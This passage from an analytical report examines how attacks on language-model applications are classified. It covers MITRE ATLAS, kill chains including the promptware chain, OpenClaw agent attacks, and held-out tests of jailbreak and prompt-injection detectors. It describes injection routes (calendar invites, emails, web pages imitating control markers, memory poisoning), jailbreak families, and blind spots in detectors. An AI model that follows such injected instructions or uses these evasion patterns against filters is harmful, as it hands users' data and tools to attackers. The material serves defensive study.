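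Each technique's number also ties it to a single objective, although Chang and colleagues say that many techniques serve several. For example, they file "detection evasion" under supply chain compromise but say that it helps with nearly every other objective. A company that selects tests by objective and isn't worried about its suppliers could therefore fail to test for it. MITRE avoids this problem by using tags, but lists some techniques more than once as a result.

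Cisco's main addition is a separate list of 25 types of harmful content, from hate speech and malware to unauthorised medical advice. Chang and colleagues recommend testing whether various jailbreak methods can produce each type. Their framework therefore uses a matrix for threats to the system and a grid of jailbreak methods and content types for what a jailbroken model might produce. This division seems sensible because a jailbreak can usually be combined with any forbidden request. Stealing a document and poisoning a dataset require different techniques, so a grid pairing every goal with every technique would have many meaningless cells.

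The levels also suit different readers. Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* suggests that executives work with objectives, security leaders with techniques, and engineers with subtechniques. This works only if the links between the levels are right, because an executive who prioritizes one objective is also choosing, perhaps unknowingly, which techniques the engineers will test.

### What the growth of ATLAS measures

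Strom and colleagues expect tactics to stay "relatively static" because attackers' goals are unlikely to change. If goals last while techniques multiply, we should see this in a catalogue that contains both. The history of ATLAS seems at first to support their expectation.

The first two rows below come from MITRE's release notes, including the launch notes (MITRE, 2021). The third comes from *MITRE ATLAS explained* by the security company Vectra AI, which cites MITRE's change log, and the last comes from CyberDefenders.

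| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Including sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 47 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 112 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 140 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 170 | 57 |

Reported ATLAS counts can be misleading. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives 170 "techniques", apparently including sub-techniques, so comparing its figure with the 66 techniques of September 2025 would greatly exaggerate the growth. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives the November 2025 totals for a version released in February 2026, which is probably a mistake because MITRE had added techniques in between.

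The number of techniques in ATLAS rose by 18 in about two months in late 2025, while the number of tactics rose from 15 to 16. Much of this growth came from people adding entries, as attackers are unlikely to have invented 18 techniques in that time. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that began in 2024 and contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with help from 16 organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase. MITRE also made it easier to submit entries and switched to monthly releases.

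The September 2025 release, for example, added 15 techniques and sub-techniques but only one case study. MITRE developed the new entries, which mostly concern AI agents, with Zenity, a company that sells security software for agents. Zenity also contributed to the first release of 2026 and describes five of the new techniques. It says one was inspired by an incident in which a backdoor used an OpenAI service to receive commands. It illustrates another, luring AI browsers into clicking on things, with a hypothetical example. Zenity has a commercial interest in a long list of threats to agents, though it may also be among the first to see them.

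Some of the growth probably reflects real changes. Few companies had AI agents with access to email and files in 2021, so attackers had little reason to develop ways of abusing them. The number of techniques and sub-techniques per case study also fell from about 3.6 at launch to 3.0 in May 2026, so MITRE has not simply been adding theoretical entries. But case studies depend on people submitting them, and some are authorised exercises. A better measure would be the number of "realized" techniques in each release, which the published totals don't show.

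The stability of the tactics is weaker evidence than it looks. ATLAS launched with 16 tactics, dropped to 15 at some point and then returned to 16, so the recent increase isn't part of a steady trend. MITRE also took most of the tactics from ATT&CK, where it had already refined them for years, but had to collect many of the techniques from scattered research.

ATT&CK's own tactics have changed more, rising from nine to 15 since 2015. Strom and colleagues explain that MITRE separated collecting data from getting it out of the network because defenders can detect the two at different points. They also explain that MITRE added Impact in 2019 after a rise in ransomware and other destructive attacks, which the catalogue did not cover because it focused on stolen information. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April record that Defense Evasion has also been split. That tactic had appeared in 84.4 percent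 of the accounts in Guru and colleagues' study, so anyone counting attacks by tactic now has to reclassify a large share of older records. Of these three changes, only the addition of Impact clearly responded to a change in attackers' goals, while the others changed how curators describe the same behaviour.

### Whether techniques are costly to change

The matrix is most useful if attackers find it hard to give up their techniques. The security specialist David Bianco made the best-known case for this in Bianco (2014), in *The Pyramid of Pain*. He ranked the things a defender can detect by how much trouble an attacker has in changing them:

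| Level, from the bottom | What an attacker must do to avoid detection |
|---|---|
| Hash values (fingerprints of exact files) | Change anything in the file, even by accident |
| IP addresses | Connect through a different server |
| Domain names | Register another name, usually for a small fee |
| Network and host artifacts | Find and remove the traces that an attack leaves behind |
| Tools | Find or build new software, test it and learn to use it |
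| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn a new way of working |

In one of Bianco's examples, an incident response team kept encountering the same attack tool for more than a year. The attackers could easily change how it communicated, but one distinctive function in its core never changed. Once the team learned to detect that function, the attackers needed a new tool. Bianco argues that techniques are even harder to replace than tools, because they reflect the attackers' training, and retraining people is expensive. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) makes the same argument, which MITRE has used as the basis for a method of detecting attacks.

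The bottom of the pyramid applies well to prompts. A filter that blocks one exact prompt is like one that blocks a file by its hash, since the attacker only has to change a word. The top is much less convincing, because an attacker who has been using role-play can switch to an encoding by copying a different prompt from the internet, without understanding why either one works. In MITRE's description of prompt crafting, attackers revise a prompt until it works consistently.

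The Sapienza challenge also suggests that attackers can switch techniques easily. The students had only two hours each, yet their conversations averaged about 1.8 technique labels. Programs can switch even faster, and the one in *Rainbow Teaming* changed styles automatically as a routine step. Claude v1.3 resisted role-play, but for each request that Wei and colleagues tried, at least one of their other attacks worked, though not always the same one.

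This evidence is indirect. It shows that people and programs can vary their techniques easily, but it doesn't measure what attackers lose when a defender blocks one. Copying a known technique takes much less effort than inventing a new one. If a developer blocked every technique in circulation, attackers would have to invent new ones, which could take considerable skill and time.

Guru and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the pyramid still holds for ordinary cyberattacks. The most common techniques changed little over the year they studied, as Bianco would expect, though defenders may not have given these attackers any reason to change. But the median account used 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues think might have indicated a mature, well-funded operation five years earlier. If a model can supply the skills an attacker lacks, learning a new technique should take less effort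 than it did in 2014.

The pyramid applies better to the parts of an attack outside the prompt. The outsider who stole the invoice could reword the hidden instructions in seconds, but rewording them wouldn't get round a rule that the accountant must approve outgoing documents. The outsider would have to deceive the accountant or find another way to get the invoice out.

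## Classifying attacks by stage: kill chains

An approval rule for outgoing documents blocks the invoice theft at its last step. A kill chain lists every stage of an attack, so a defender can look for the easiest ones to block. Unlike ATLAS tactics, the stages come in order.

### Lockheed Martin's seven stages

The term comes from the US military, whose kill chain runs from finding a target to assessing the effects of hitting it. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it to intrusions at the defence company Lockheed Martin. Well-funded groups were trying to steal secrets over several years, often through software flaws that nobody had fixed yet. Hutchins and colleagues argued that a company couldn't protect itself by patching flaws and responding after a break-in. They divided an intrusion into seven stages:

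1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and chooses targets, for example from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as a PDF file.
3. Delivery: the intruder gets the file to the target, usually by email, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, either through a software flaw or because a user has been tricked.
5. Installation: the code installs a backdoor so that the intruder can stay.
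6. Command and control: the infected computer contacts a server through which the intruder gives it orders.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came to do, which is typically to copy data and send it out.

According to Hutchins and colleagues, "just one mitigation" breaks the chain, because the intruder has to complete every stage. The chance of a successful intrusion, p, is then

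p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

where each factor is the chance of completing one stage after completing all the earlier ones. If any factor is zero, so is p. This requires a block that always works and that the intruder can't get round. A defence that stops nine attempts in ten only divides p by ten, and an intruder can roughly make up for that by trying ten times as often.

The paper's main example is from March 2009. Someone sent five Lockheed Martin employees an email about an aerospace conference, with a PDF that exploited a known flaw. A similar email followed the next day. The company stopped both attacks, and its analysts recorded the details of each stage. Nearly three weeks later, a third email arrived with a new sender, new recipients and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft. But the attacker had sent it from the same internet address as the second email and reused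 the installer and the backdoor, so the defenders blocked it.

In this case, analysing attacks by stage helped against a previously unseen exploit because the attacker kept much of the rest of the attack the same. However, this is a single example, and the model's inventors chose it. Hutchins and colleagues expect such repetition because intruders have to reuse tools to keep their costs down, but prompts are much easier to replace.

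A defender can also break the chain at a late stage. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) describes how Lockheed Martin in 2011 stopped an intruder who was already inside its network. Staff at first took the intruder, who had valid credentials, for a new colleague.

### The promptware kill chain

Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, applied the idea to products built on language models. By "promptware" they mean any input, including images and audio, that exploits a model to do harm with the permissions of the application around it. Their January version had five stages. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), a team that includes all three, expanded it to seven in February:

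1. Initial access: malicious instructions enter the text that the model processes, through direct or indirect prompt injection. The attacker gains a chance to direct the model, which is enough if the model would carry out the request anyway.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do things that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker gains the use of abilities that the model already had.
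3. Reconnaissance: the model reveals which tools, data and services it can reach. The attack can then choose its next step without the attacker having studied the system beforehand.
4. Persistence: the instructions enter the assistant's long-term memory or a collection of documents that it searches. The attacker no longer has to inject them again for each conversation.
5. Command and control: the model fetches new instructions from a place the attacker controls. The attacker can now change the attack's purpose while it is under way.
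6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, applications or devices. The attacker gains more victims and reaches systems that the original entry point didn't expose.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data or money, runs code or operates physical devices. The possible damage depends on the application's tools and permissions, and on whether a person has to confirm its actions.

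In a kill chain, prompt injection and jailbreaking are stages of an attack, whereas many taxonomies treat them as whole attacks. An analyst therefore doesn't have to choose between the two labels when a poisoned document both gives the model instructions and gets it to ignore its rules.

But the boundary between the two stages is unclear. Nassi and colleagues broke down seven attacks for the January version, and in four of them the privilege escalation consisted of overriding the model's earlier instructions. Many prompt injections do this just to get the model to act on the injected text, so a single sentence can count as both stages.

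McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, also points out that writers use "privilege escalation" to mean both getting past a model's refusals and making an agent misuse access it already has. The invoice theft is an example of the second, since the assistant already had permission to send email and probably had no reason to refuse. Training the model to refuse more harmful requests would do little to prevent this, but narrower permissions could.

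### Thirty-six incidents

Nassi and colleagues used the chain to analyse earlier attacks, including some of their own. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. Google's assistant read the title when the victim asked about upcoming meetings. Following the instructions, the assistant waited for an ordinary reply from the victim before acting, which got round a limit on what it could do immediately after reading untrusted material. It then opened Zoom and streamed video of the victim. The attack had five stages, with no reconnaissance or command and control.

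The attack in *Here Comes the AI Worm*, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, also reached five stages. An email used role-play to make an assistant copy private data and the email's own instructions into messages it was drafting. When the victim sent these messages, the recipients' assistants could become infected too.

In both attacks, the persistence stage required no extra work because the invitation stayed in the calendar and the email stayed in the mailbox, where the assistant could find them again. The email to the accountant might count as persistent for the same reason. The number of stages in an attack therefore depends on where the application keeps its data as well as on what the attacker does.

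For the seven-stage version, Nassi and colleagues surveyed 36 incidents:

| Period | Incidents | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Share with at least four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 58% |
| 2025 to early 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 71% |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 61% |

They conclude that attacks have progressed from two or three stages to four or more, but the evidence for this trend is fairly weak. The 2023 row has only three incidents, and the difference between 58 and 71 percent could easily be due to chance. Also, many of the attacks were demonstrations by researchers, who may prefer to publish elaborate attacks.

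No incident had more than five stages, and only two incidents used prompts for command and control. In several others, the attacker used a prompt injection to run code on the victim's computer and then controlled it with ordinary malware. The defender then faces a conventional intrusion, and filtering the model's input won't remove the malware.

Classifying by stage was more informative about defences. Nassi and colleagues compared 21 kinds of defence and found that most work had gone into the first two stages. Three kinds address command and control, three address lateral movement and none address reconnaissance. A list of jailbreak techniques wouldn't have revealed these gaps, because it covers ways to phrase a malicious instruction but not what happens after the model follows it.

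Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), explaining the promptware chain in the online publication Lawfare, argue that current language models can't be made immune to prompt injection. They advise defenders to assume that attackers will gain initial access and to concentrate on the later stages. This is nearly the opposite of the approach taken by Hutchins and colleagues at Lockheed Martin, who wanted to move detection to earlier stages, before an intruder got in.

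### Where the stage lists differ

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, which appeared in September 2025, has five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. It also has a loop called "iterate/pivot", in which an attacker who controls an agent uses it to poison more data, change its goals or send it new orders. The three lists roughly correspond as follows:

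| What happens | Lockheed Martin | NVIDIA | Promptware, seven stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker studies the target | Reconnaissance | Recon | No stage |
| The attacker prepares the malicious input | Weaponization | Poison | No stage |
| The input reaches the target | Delivery | Poison | Initial access |
| The input takes effect | Exploitation | Hijack | Initial access, privilege escalation |
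| The hijacked model reveals what it can reach | No stage | No stage | Reconnaissance |
| The attacker's influence lasts | Installation | Persist | Persistence |
| The attacker sends new orders | Command and control | Iterate/pivot | Command and control |
| The attack spreads | Actions on objectives | Iterate/pivot | Lateral movement |
| The attacker achieves the goal | Actions on objectives | Impact | Actions on objective |

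The biggest difference is in reconnaissance. In NVIDIA's chain it comes first, when the attacker reads documentation and probes the application for errors. In the promptware chain it comes third, and the hijacked model carries it out. NVIDIA suggests removing useful details from error messages and watching for users who seem to be probing the system, but neither defence would do much against a hijacked agent that can list its own tools.

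NVIDIA's kill chain also has no separate stage for jailbreaking. In its worked example, an attacker learns that an application collects posts from a public forum and hides instructions in one of them. When another user asks about the same topic, the application retrieves the post, and the model encodes internal documents in its answer. The user's browser then sends them to the attacker's server. NVIDIA doesn't mention the model refusing anything, so the example might lack the promptware chain's second stage. It also lacks the loop, because the application follows a fixed procedure and can't plan further steps.

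Other kinds of system have needed different lists of stages. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) presents a kill chain for attacks on AI agents that test networks for weaknesses. The attacker sets up a decoy computer and waits for the agent to attack it. In one example, the agent downloads a planted program, inspects it and runs it, without any explicit prompt injection. This example doesn't fit the promptware chain well, because that chain's first stage is defined as prompt injection.

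With lists this different, the number of stages in an attack means little unless the analyst says which chain they used.

### A chain in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can carry out tasks on a user's computer without constant supervision. MITRE (2026) investigated four attacks on it that had come to light between 25 January and 3 February. In one of them, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious web page could put the agent under an attacker's remote control. MITRE used its own ATLAS labels, but the attack also fits the promptware stages:

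| Step | Promptware stage | How a defender might block it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a web page that contains planted instructions | Initial access | Filter what the model reads |
| The text imitates OpenClaw's control markers, and the model calls a tool that can run any command | Privilege escalation | Restrict tools while the agent handles untrusted material |
| A script adds instructions to the agent's future system prompts | Persistence | Stop untrusted material from changing memory or settings |
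| The agent receives new commands from a remote server | Command and control | Block connections to unknown servers |

The second row is debatable, because the text impersonated a trusted source and may not have had to overcome a refusal. The sequence is still useful, because a defender who knew only that the attack was a prompt injection might stop at filtering web pages and have no defense against instructions already in the system prompt.

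The other three attacks took different routes:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet. The researcher could read stored credentials and, by prompting the agent, gain full control of the container it ran in.
- Researchers published an add-on for OpenClaw with a hidden prompt that let them run code on users' computers.
- A researcher found that one click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings. An attacker could then turn off the requirement for user confirmation and run commands outside the agent's protected environment.

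MITRE drew the attacks on a single graph, with each one as a path through a series of ATLAS techniques. The graph makes it easy to see which techniques several attacks share. These included direct and indirect prompt injection, getting the agent to use its tools, and modifying its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. If attackers do rely on them, blocking one could disrupt several attacks that look unrelated.

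A common technique isn't necessarily a chokepoint, though. Prompts were central to three of the attacks, but the one-click attack used an ordinary web vulnerability, so a perfect defence against prompt injection might not have stopped it. The four attacks were also demonstrations by researchers against a single product, so they can't establish which techniques criminals depend on. To find out, a defender would have to block a technique and see whether attackers switched to another.

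The one-click attack also matters for the office assistant, because a rule requiring the accountant to approve outgoing documents protects the company only if an attacker can't use the assistant to switch the rule off.

Researchers have started to report test results by stage as well. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), attacks on one variant, MaxClaw, succeeded 20 percent of the time at the planning stage and 20.24 percent at the stage where the agent uses its tools. The share of attacks that get through both stages could be well above the roughly 4 percent found by multiplying these figures, because attacks that pass the first stage may pass the second much more than 20 percent of the time. According to the study, an attack that gets past the first defences has a considerable chance of continuing.

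### Attacks with almost no chain

Suppose someone uses a single role-play prompt to get weapon instructions from a chatbot. The prompt provides initial access and privilege escalation, and the reply completes the attacker's objective. The attacker has no memory to poison and no other system to reach. A defender can check the prompt and the reply, but between them can interrupt only the model's own processing.

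McHugh says a plain jailbreak shouldn't be forced into a diagram made for complex attacks on agents. A kill chain also can't distinguish these jailbreaks from one another. Every attack in the MLCommons tree is a single prompt, so nearly all of them would have the same few stages, whether they used misspellings, encodings or role-play.

Some tests of agents leave out short attacks on purpose. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) keeps only prompt injections with at least two steps that materially advance the attack. This makes sense for testing defences against staged attacks, but an agent that does well on such a test could still give a harmful answer to a single prompt.

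The number of stages in an attack is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. An attack that gets a model to help with a weapon could be far more dangerous than a five-stage attack that steals a calendar. In early 2025 a thief got into the dashboard of AiXBT, a cryptocurrency trading agent, and queued commands that made it transfer about $105,000. Nothing in Nassi and colleagues' account suggests that the thief needed persistence or lateral movement.

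Attackers can also skip stages. This weakens the claim that blocking any one stage stops the attack, because the attacker may not need that stage. Hutchins and colleagues described intruders who reached their objectives only after completing six earlier stages, but none of the 36 promptware incidents had all seven stages. Schneier and colleagues say that command and control isn't strictly required. Nassi and colleagues accept that attackers may skip stages, merge them or run them at the same time, and call their chain "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy".

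Another objection is that later stages often reuse familiar prompts in new places. *SoK* treats memory poisoning as a new channel for existing ways of constructing an injection. This is reasonable for someone building a detector, since the same malicious sentence may appear in an email or in an assistant's memory. It is less helpful to someone cleaning up after an attack, because deleting the email doesn't remove instructions that the assistant has already saved and reads at the start of every conversation.

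### Agents with tools and memory

Kill chains are most useful for agents because an agent's tools and memory let an attacker do more after the first prompt and give a defender more places to intervene. Nassi and colleagues suggest judging an application by how many stages it makes possible, as well as by how easily someone can inject a prompt. The company with the office assistant could do this before any attack by checking whether the assistant keeps a memory, fetches web pages, contacts other people or sends documents without approval.

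This can help against unfamiliar attacks for a different reason than in the Lockheed Martin case, where the defenders in 2009 recognised an attacker's old tools. A company that gives its assistant no long-term memory doesn't have to recognise anything, because the assistant can't save any prompts. But the assistant also can't save what the accountant wanted it to remember. Nassi and colleagues found that every defence able to prevent a stage outright, instead of making it less likely, significantly reduced usability.

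The company still has to choose the right stage to block. The invoice theft needed little more than a way in and a way to send the document out, so removing the assistant's memory wouldn't have stopped it.

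## Do defences trained on known techniques catch new ones?

Filtering prompts requires recognising an attack, whereas removing an assistant's memory does not. Developers can train a filter only on attacks they already have. Claims that a filter also catches new attacks depend heavily on what the testers counted as new.

### The held-out family test

Developers often shuffle their examples, train a detector on about 90 percent of them and test it on the rest. If the collection has 300 encoded prompts, about 270 go into training and 30 into the test. The detector wasn't trained on those 30 prompts, but it was trained on many that look almost the same.

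A held-out family test keeps all attacks of one family out of a detector's training data and uses them only to test it. For example, the detector might train on role-play and direct orders, then be tested on encoded prompts. Testers usually repeat this with each family in turn.

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, tested a small language model trained to separate prompt injections from harmless prompts. The detector was 100 percent accurate when the data was split randomly into training and test sets. Its accuracy fell to 75.5 percent on a test set that included three types of attack missing from training: disguised text such as Base64, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Labelling every prompt in that set malicious would have scored 66.0 percent.

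The detector caught every attack of the types it had trained on, even though Akhi had used different wording for the test. Among the types it hadn't trained on, it caught 88.1 percent of the split instructions but only 18.2 percent of the disguised attacks.

Random splits overstate performance partly because prompts repeat. In Akhi's random split, 70.1 percent of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Researchers also often combine public datasets, some of which contain only attacks and others only harmless text. A detector can then score well by learning what each dataset looks like. For example, it might treat anything resembling an office email as harmless.

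Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that a simple classifier reading a model's internal features could identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6 percent accuracy, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. Fomin then trained attack detectors on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out. For detectors based on Llama 3.1, the score for ranking attacks above harmless prompts fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

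Fomin also held out whole categories of attack, which lets us compare a new dataset with a new category:

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset held out | Accuracy with the whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |

For jailbreaks and indirect injections, an unfamiliar category was barely harder than an unfamiliar dataset. A test on held-out families can therefore still be too easy if all the families come from the same collection, because the detector can rely on features the whole collection shares. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts explain the entire drop, and removing the 14 clearest ones hardly changed the score.

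### Jailbreaks of an unseen type

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, got much better results. They trained BERT, an older language model often used for sorting text, to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. With random splits it caught 98.3 percent of jailbreaks. They then held out five types of jailbreak, one at a time:

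| Held-out type | What the prompt does | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 100% |
| Sudo mode | Claims to unlock unrestricted output | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Asks the model to simulate being jailbroken | 96% |
| Character role-play | Gives the model a part to play | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | Argues that breaking the rules is morally right | 92% |

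Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more distinct a jailbreak's strategy is, the less likely the detector is to catch it. The top three types in the table all belong to the privilege escalation group, so when the researchers held out one of them, the detector still trained on the other two. The detector had no such related types to train on when they held out ethical appeal.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on ethical appeals, and the researchers' labelled examples included only ten of them. The test was probably also easier than it looks. Hawkins and colleagues labelled most of the jailbreaks by type using classifiers that were a little over 80 percent accurate, so some ethical appeals may have stayed in the training data under the wrong label. The study also left out attacks in other languages and attacks made of random characters, which might have been more distinct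 than anything in the table.

AdvGuard, a detector described in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), did even better. It looks for attempts to extract an operator's hidden instructions. When its developers held out each of four attack families in turn, it caught 99.98 percent of the unseen attacks on average and raised no false alarms. However, all four families have the same goal, so AdvGuard may have learned to recognise what attackers ask for, as defences trained only on plain harmful requests are meant to do. The result doesn't show that it would catch attacks with a different goal.

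The probes in *BASIS* transferred well between six types of prompt injection, but their task was also easier than the number of types suggests. One type, "combined injection", presumably reuses some of the others. The attacks were non-adaptive, meaning nobody had rewritten them to get past the probes.

Kirch and colleagues' probes often did worse than guessing on an unseen jailbreak method, which seems to contradict these results. But their probes had the harder task of predicting which jailbreaks would succeed. The detectors above only had to recognise that a prompt was an attack, and a role-play prompt still looks like role-play when it fails.

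### Learning a new type from a few examples

If a detector misses a new type of attack, its developers can retrain it with examples of that type. Akhi found that very few are needed. Adding 15 disguised attacks and nine split ones raised accuracy from 66.7 to 96.5 percent on a test set of the remaining attacks of those types and the harmless prompts. Using more of the original training data or a larger model made no consistent difference.

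The detector hadn't just memorised the 24 examples, because it also caught attacks that used other encodings and other introductory phrases. Unfortunately, it had learned the wrong lesson. Akhi wrote another 200 prompts in unfamiliar formats, half of them harmless, and tested the detector before and after the extra training:

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised attacks caught | 23.3% | 96.0% |
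| Harmless disguised text allowed | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Split attacks caught | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Harmless split text allowed | 76.7% | 35.3% |

The detector now treated almost any encoded text as an attack, because its training included no harmless encoded text. A programmer who pasted Base64 into a chatbot for an innocent reason would usually be blocked. ProtectAI v2, a publicly available detector, had the same problem. It caught 98 percent of the disguised attacks in this test but allowed only 12 percent of the harmless disguised text.

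A high detection rate for a new technique is therefore weak evidence unless the test also includes harmless prompts that use the same technique. Such a test is easy to arrange for encodings but harder for techniques such as appeals to ethics, because people have many ordinary reasons to discuss right and wrong with a chatbot.

### Whether new attacks reuse old parts

New attacks might be easier to catch if most of them are new combinations of known techniques. For example, an attacker might translate a request, put it in a story and split it across several variables. Each step would be familiar even if nobody had combined them before. Defenders could then train on a fairly short list of techniques instead of trying to cover every possible attack.

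Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, built a defence on this idea. They analysed thirteen jailbreak techniques and extracted 21 "meta-operations", which are basic ways to hide a harmful request, such as replacing words or translating them. Unlike the proposed causes of jailbreaks, these operations are visible in the prompt. The researchers trained a model in two stages:

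1. The model learns from worked examples. Each one considers the prompt as a whole, examines suspicious parts, names the operations, works out the hidden request and gives a safe answer.
2. The model practises by reinforcement learning. It earns rewards for correct answers and consistent reasoning, with a bonus that encourages it to look for operations missing from the list.

The researchers then tested it on four attacks that they say the list didn't cover. The table gives the attacks' success rates on the model Qwen2.5-7B for 100 harmful requests. SafeDecoding is an existing defence that changes how a model picks its words.

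| Unseen attack | No defence | First stage only | Both stages | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunctionAttack | 88.3% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.2% |
| FlipAttack | 94.4% | 32.7% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| SeqAR | 93.2% | 27.9% | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| QueryAttack | 91.1% | 24.9% | 3.9% | 9.2% |

The full method's figures come from Pu and colleagues' main results, because their comparison of training stages seems to repeat the Llama figures under the Qwen label.

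The defence worked well and reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 15.1 to 8.2 percent. But SafeDecoding, which involves no reasoning about operations, came within about nine points of it on every attack, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the theory that attacks consist of reusable parts. The worked examples alone left attack success rates of 13 to 33 percent, so learning the known operations wasn't enough.

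In another experiment, Pu and colleagues based the defence on operations from only two or three of five attacks and tested it on the others. Operations from ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, which hide requests in invented scenarios and programming tasks, protected especially well against unseen attacks. Operations from PAIR and FlipAttack transferred less well. The researchers suggest that transfer depends on whether operations do similar things, even if they look different. For example, nesting a request in a scenario is much more like hiding it in a function's parameters, as FunctionAttack does, than adding noise to the beginning of the text, as FlipAttack does.

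This is similar to what Hawkins and colleagues found with ethical appeals. It also fits an earlier study by Ball and colleagues, who compared the internal changes that different types of jailbreak cause in a model. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction, which suggests that the changes are only partly similar.

None of this directly shows that new attacks recombine old operations. If the four unseen attacks use unlisted operations, the main experiment tested whether a defence can handle new operations. A direct test would compare results on attacks that combine listed operations in ways missing from training with results on attacks that contain a new operation. How broadly the operations are defined also matters. If the list included an operation as broad as "changes the wording", nearly every future attack would count as a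 recombination, but a defender would learn very little from the list.

### Attacks that change over time

Researchers can also split attacks by date, which is closer to what a company faces after it installs a filter. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

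This is a small loss compared with Akhi's result, but many of the later jailbreaks weren't new. Piet and colleagues drew some of their data from a website where users voted for jailbreaks, and they sampled popular ones more often. A jailbreak from the spring could therefore keep appearing in the autumn, which probably made the detector look better than it would have on new jailbreaks alone. Piet and colleagues also studied only reusable jailbreaks written by people, and assumed attackers weren't trying to avoid the detector.

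Retraining the detector every week on its own decisions, with no new human labels, reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4 to 0.3 percent at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. This works only if jailbreaks change gradually. Each week's detector labels the training data for the next, so it has to recognise most of the new jailbreaks already, and retraining can't help with an attack that it misses completely.

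For those attacks, Piet and colleagues tried a monitor that doesn't rely on knowing the technique. It removes the harmful request from a suspicious prompt, attaches the rest to other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. It missed more jailbreaks overall (4.1 percent, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent) but was better at finding some new kinds, including suffixes generated by a program. The method depends on the jailbreak working for many requests, so it could easily miss one that works for only a few.

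### Detecting that an attack is unfamiliar

A defender with an incomplete list of attacks could try to detect attacks that aren't on it. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for this. It monitors a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm if no known attack method explains them. A switch from one known method to another shouldn't trigger the alarm.

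The method, called Persist-3, works as follows:

1. Record the model's internal activations for each prompt and measure how far they are from those typical of each known attack method.
2. Compare this distance with the distances of saved prompts from the same method. If there are n saved prompts and m of them are at least as far out as the new one, then p = (1 + m) / (n + 1).
3. Convert p into evidence against the method, −log p, and average it over the last ten prompts.
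4. Find the known method with the least evidence against it, which is the best available explanation.
5. Raise an alarm if even this evidence stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Suppose there are 99 saved role-play prompts. A new prompt that is farther out than all of them has p = 0.01, which gives 4.6 units of evidence that it isn't ordinary role-play. A prompt in the middle of the group has p of about 0.5 and gives only 0.7. It takes several strange prompts in a row to prove much.

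Qian and colleagues tested this with eleven attack methods, treating each in turn as unknown. The streams contained 1,000 prompts and switched methods halfway through. Persist-3 detected 45.8 percent of the switches to an unknown method, while a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8 percent. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that used a single known method.

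Detection again depended on similarity. The farther an unknown method was from its nearest known neighbour, the more often the detector caught it, with a correlation of 0.98. An ordinary filter, by contrast, does best on attacks that resemble its training data, so the two could complement each other.

Qian and colleagues added their detectors to two existing filters and sent every prompt after an alarm for stricter review. The share of otherwise successful attacks that the first filter blocked rose from 39.7 percent to 47.1 percent with Persist-3 and 49.7 percent with the cumulative version. The second filter's rate rose from 30.4 percent to 37.4 and 40.0 percent. Every 100 extra reviews stopped five to eight more attacks, assuming the reviewers always prevented the harmful answer. The experiment replayed old prompts on Llama 2, a model from 2023.

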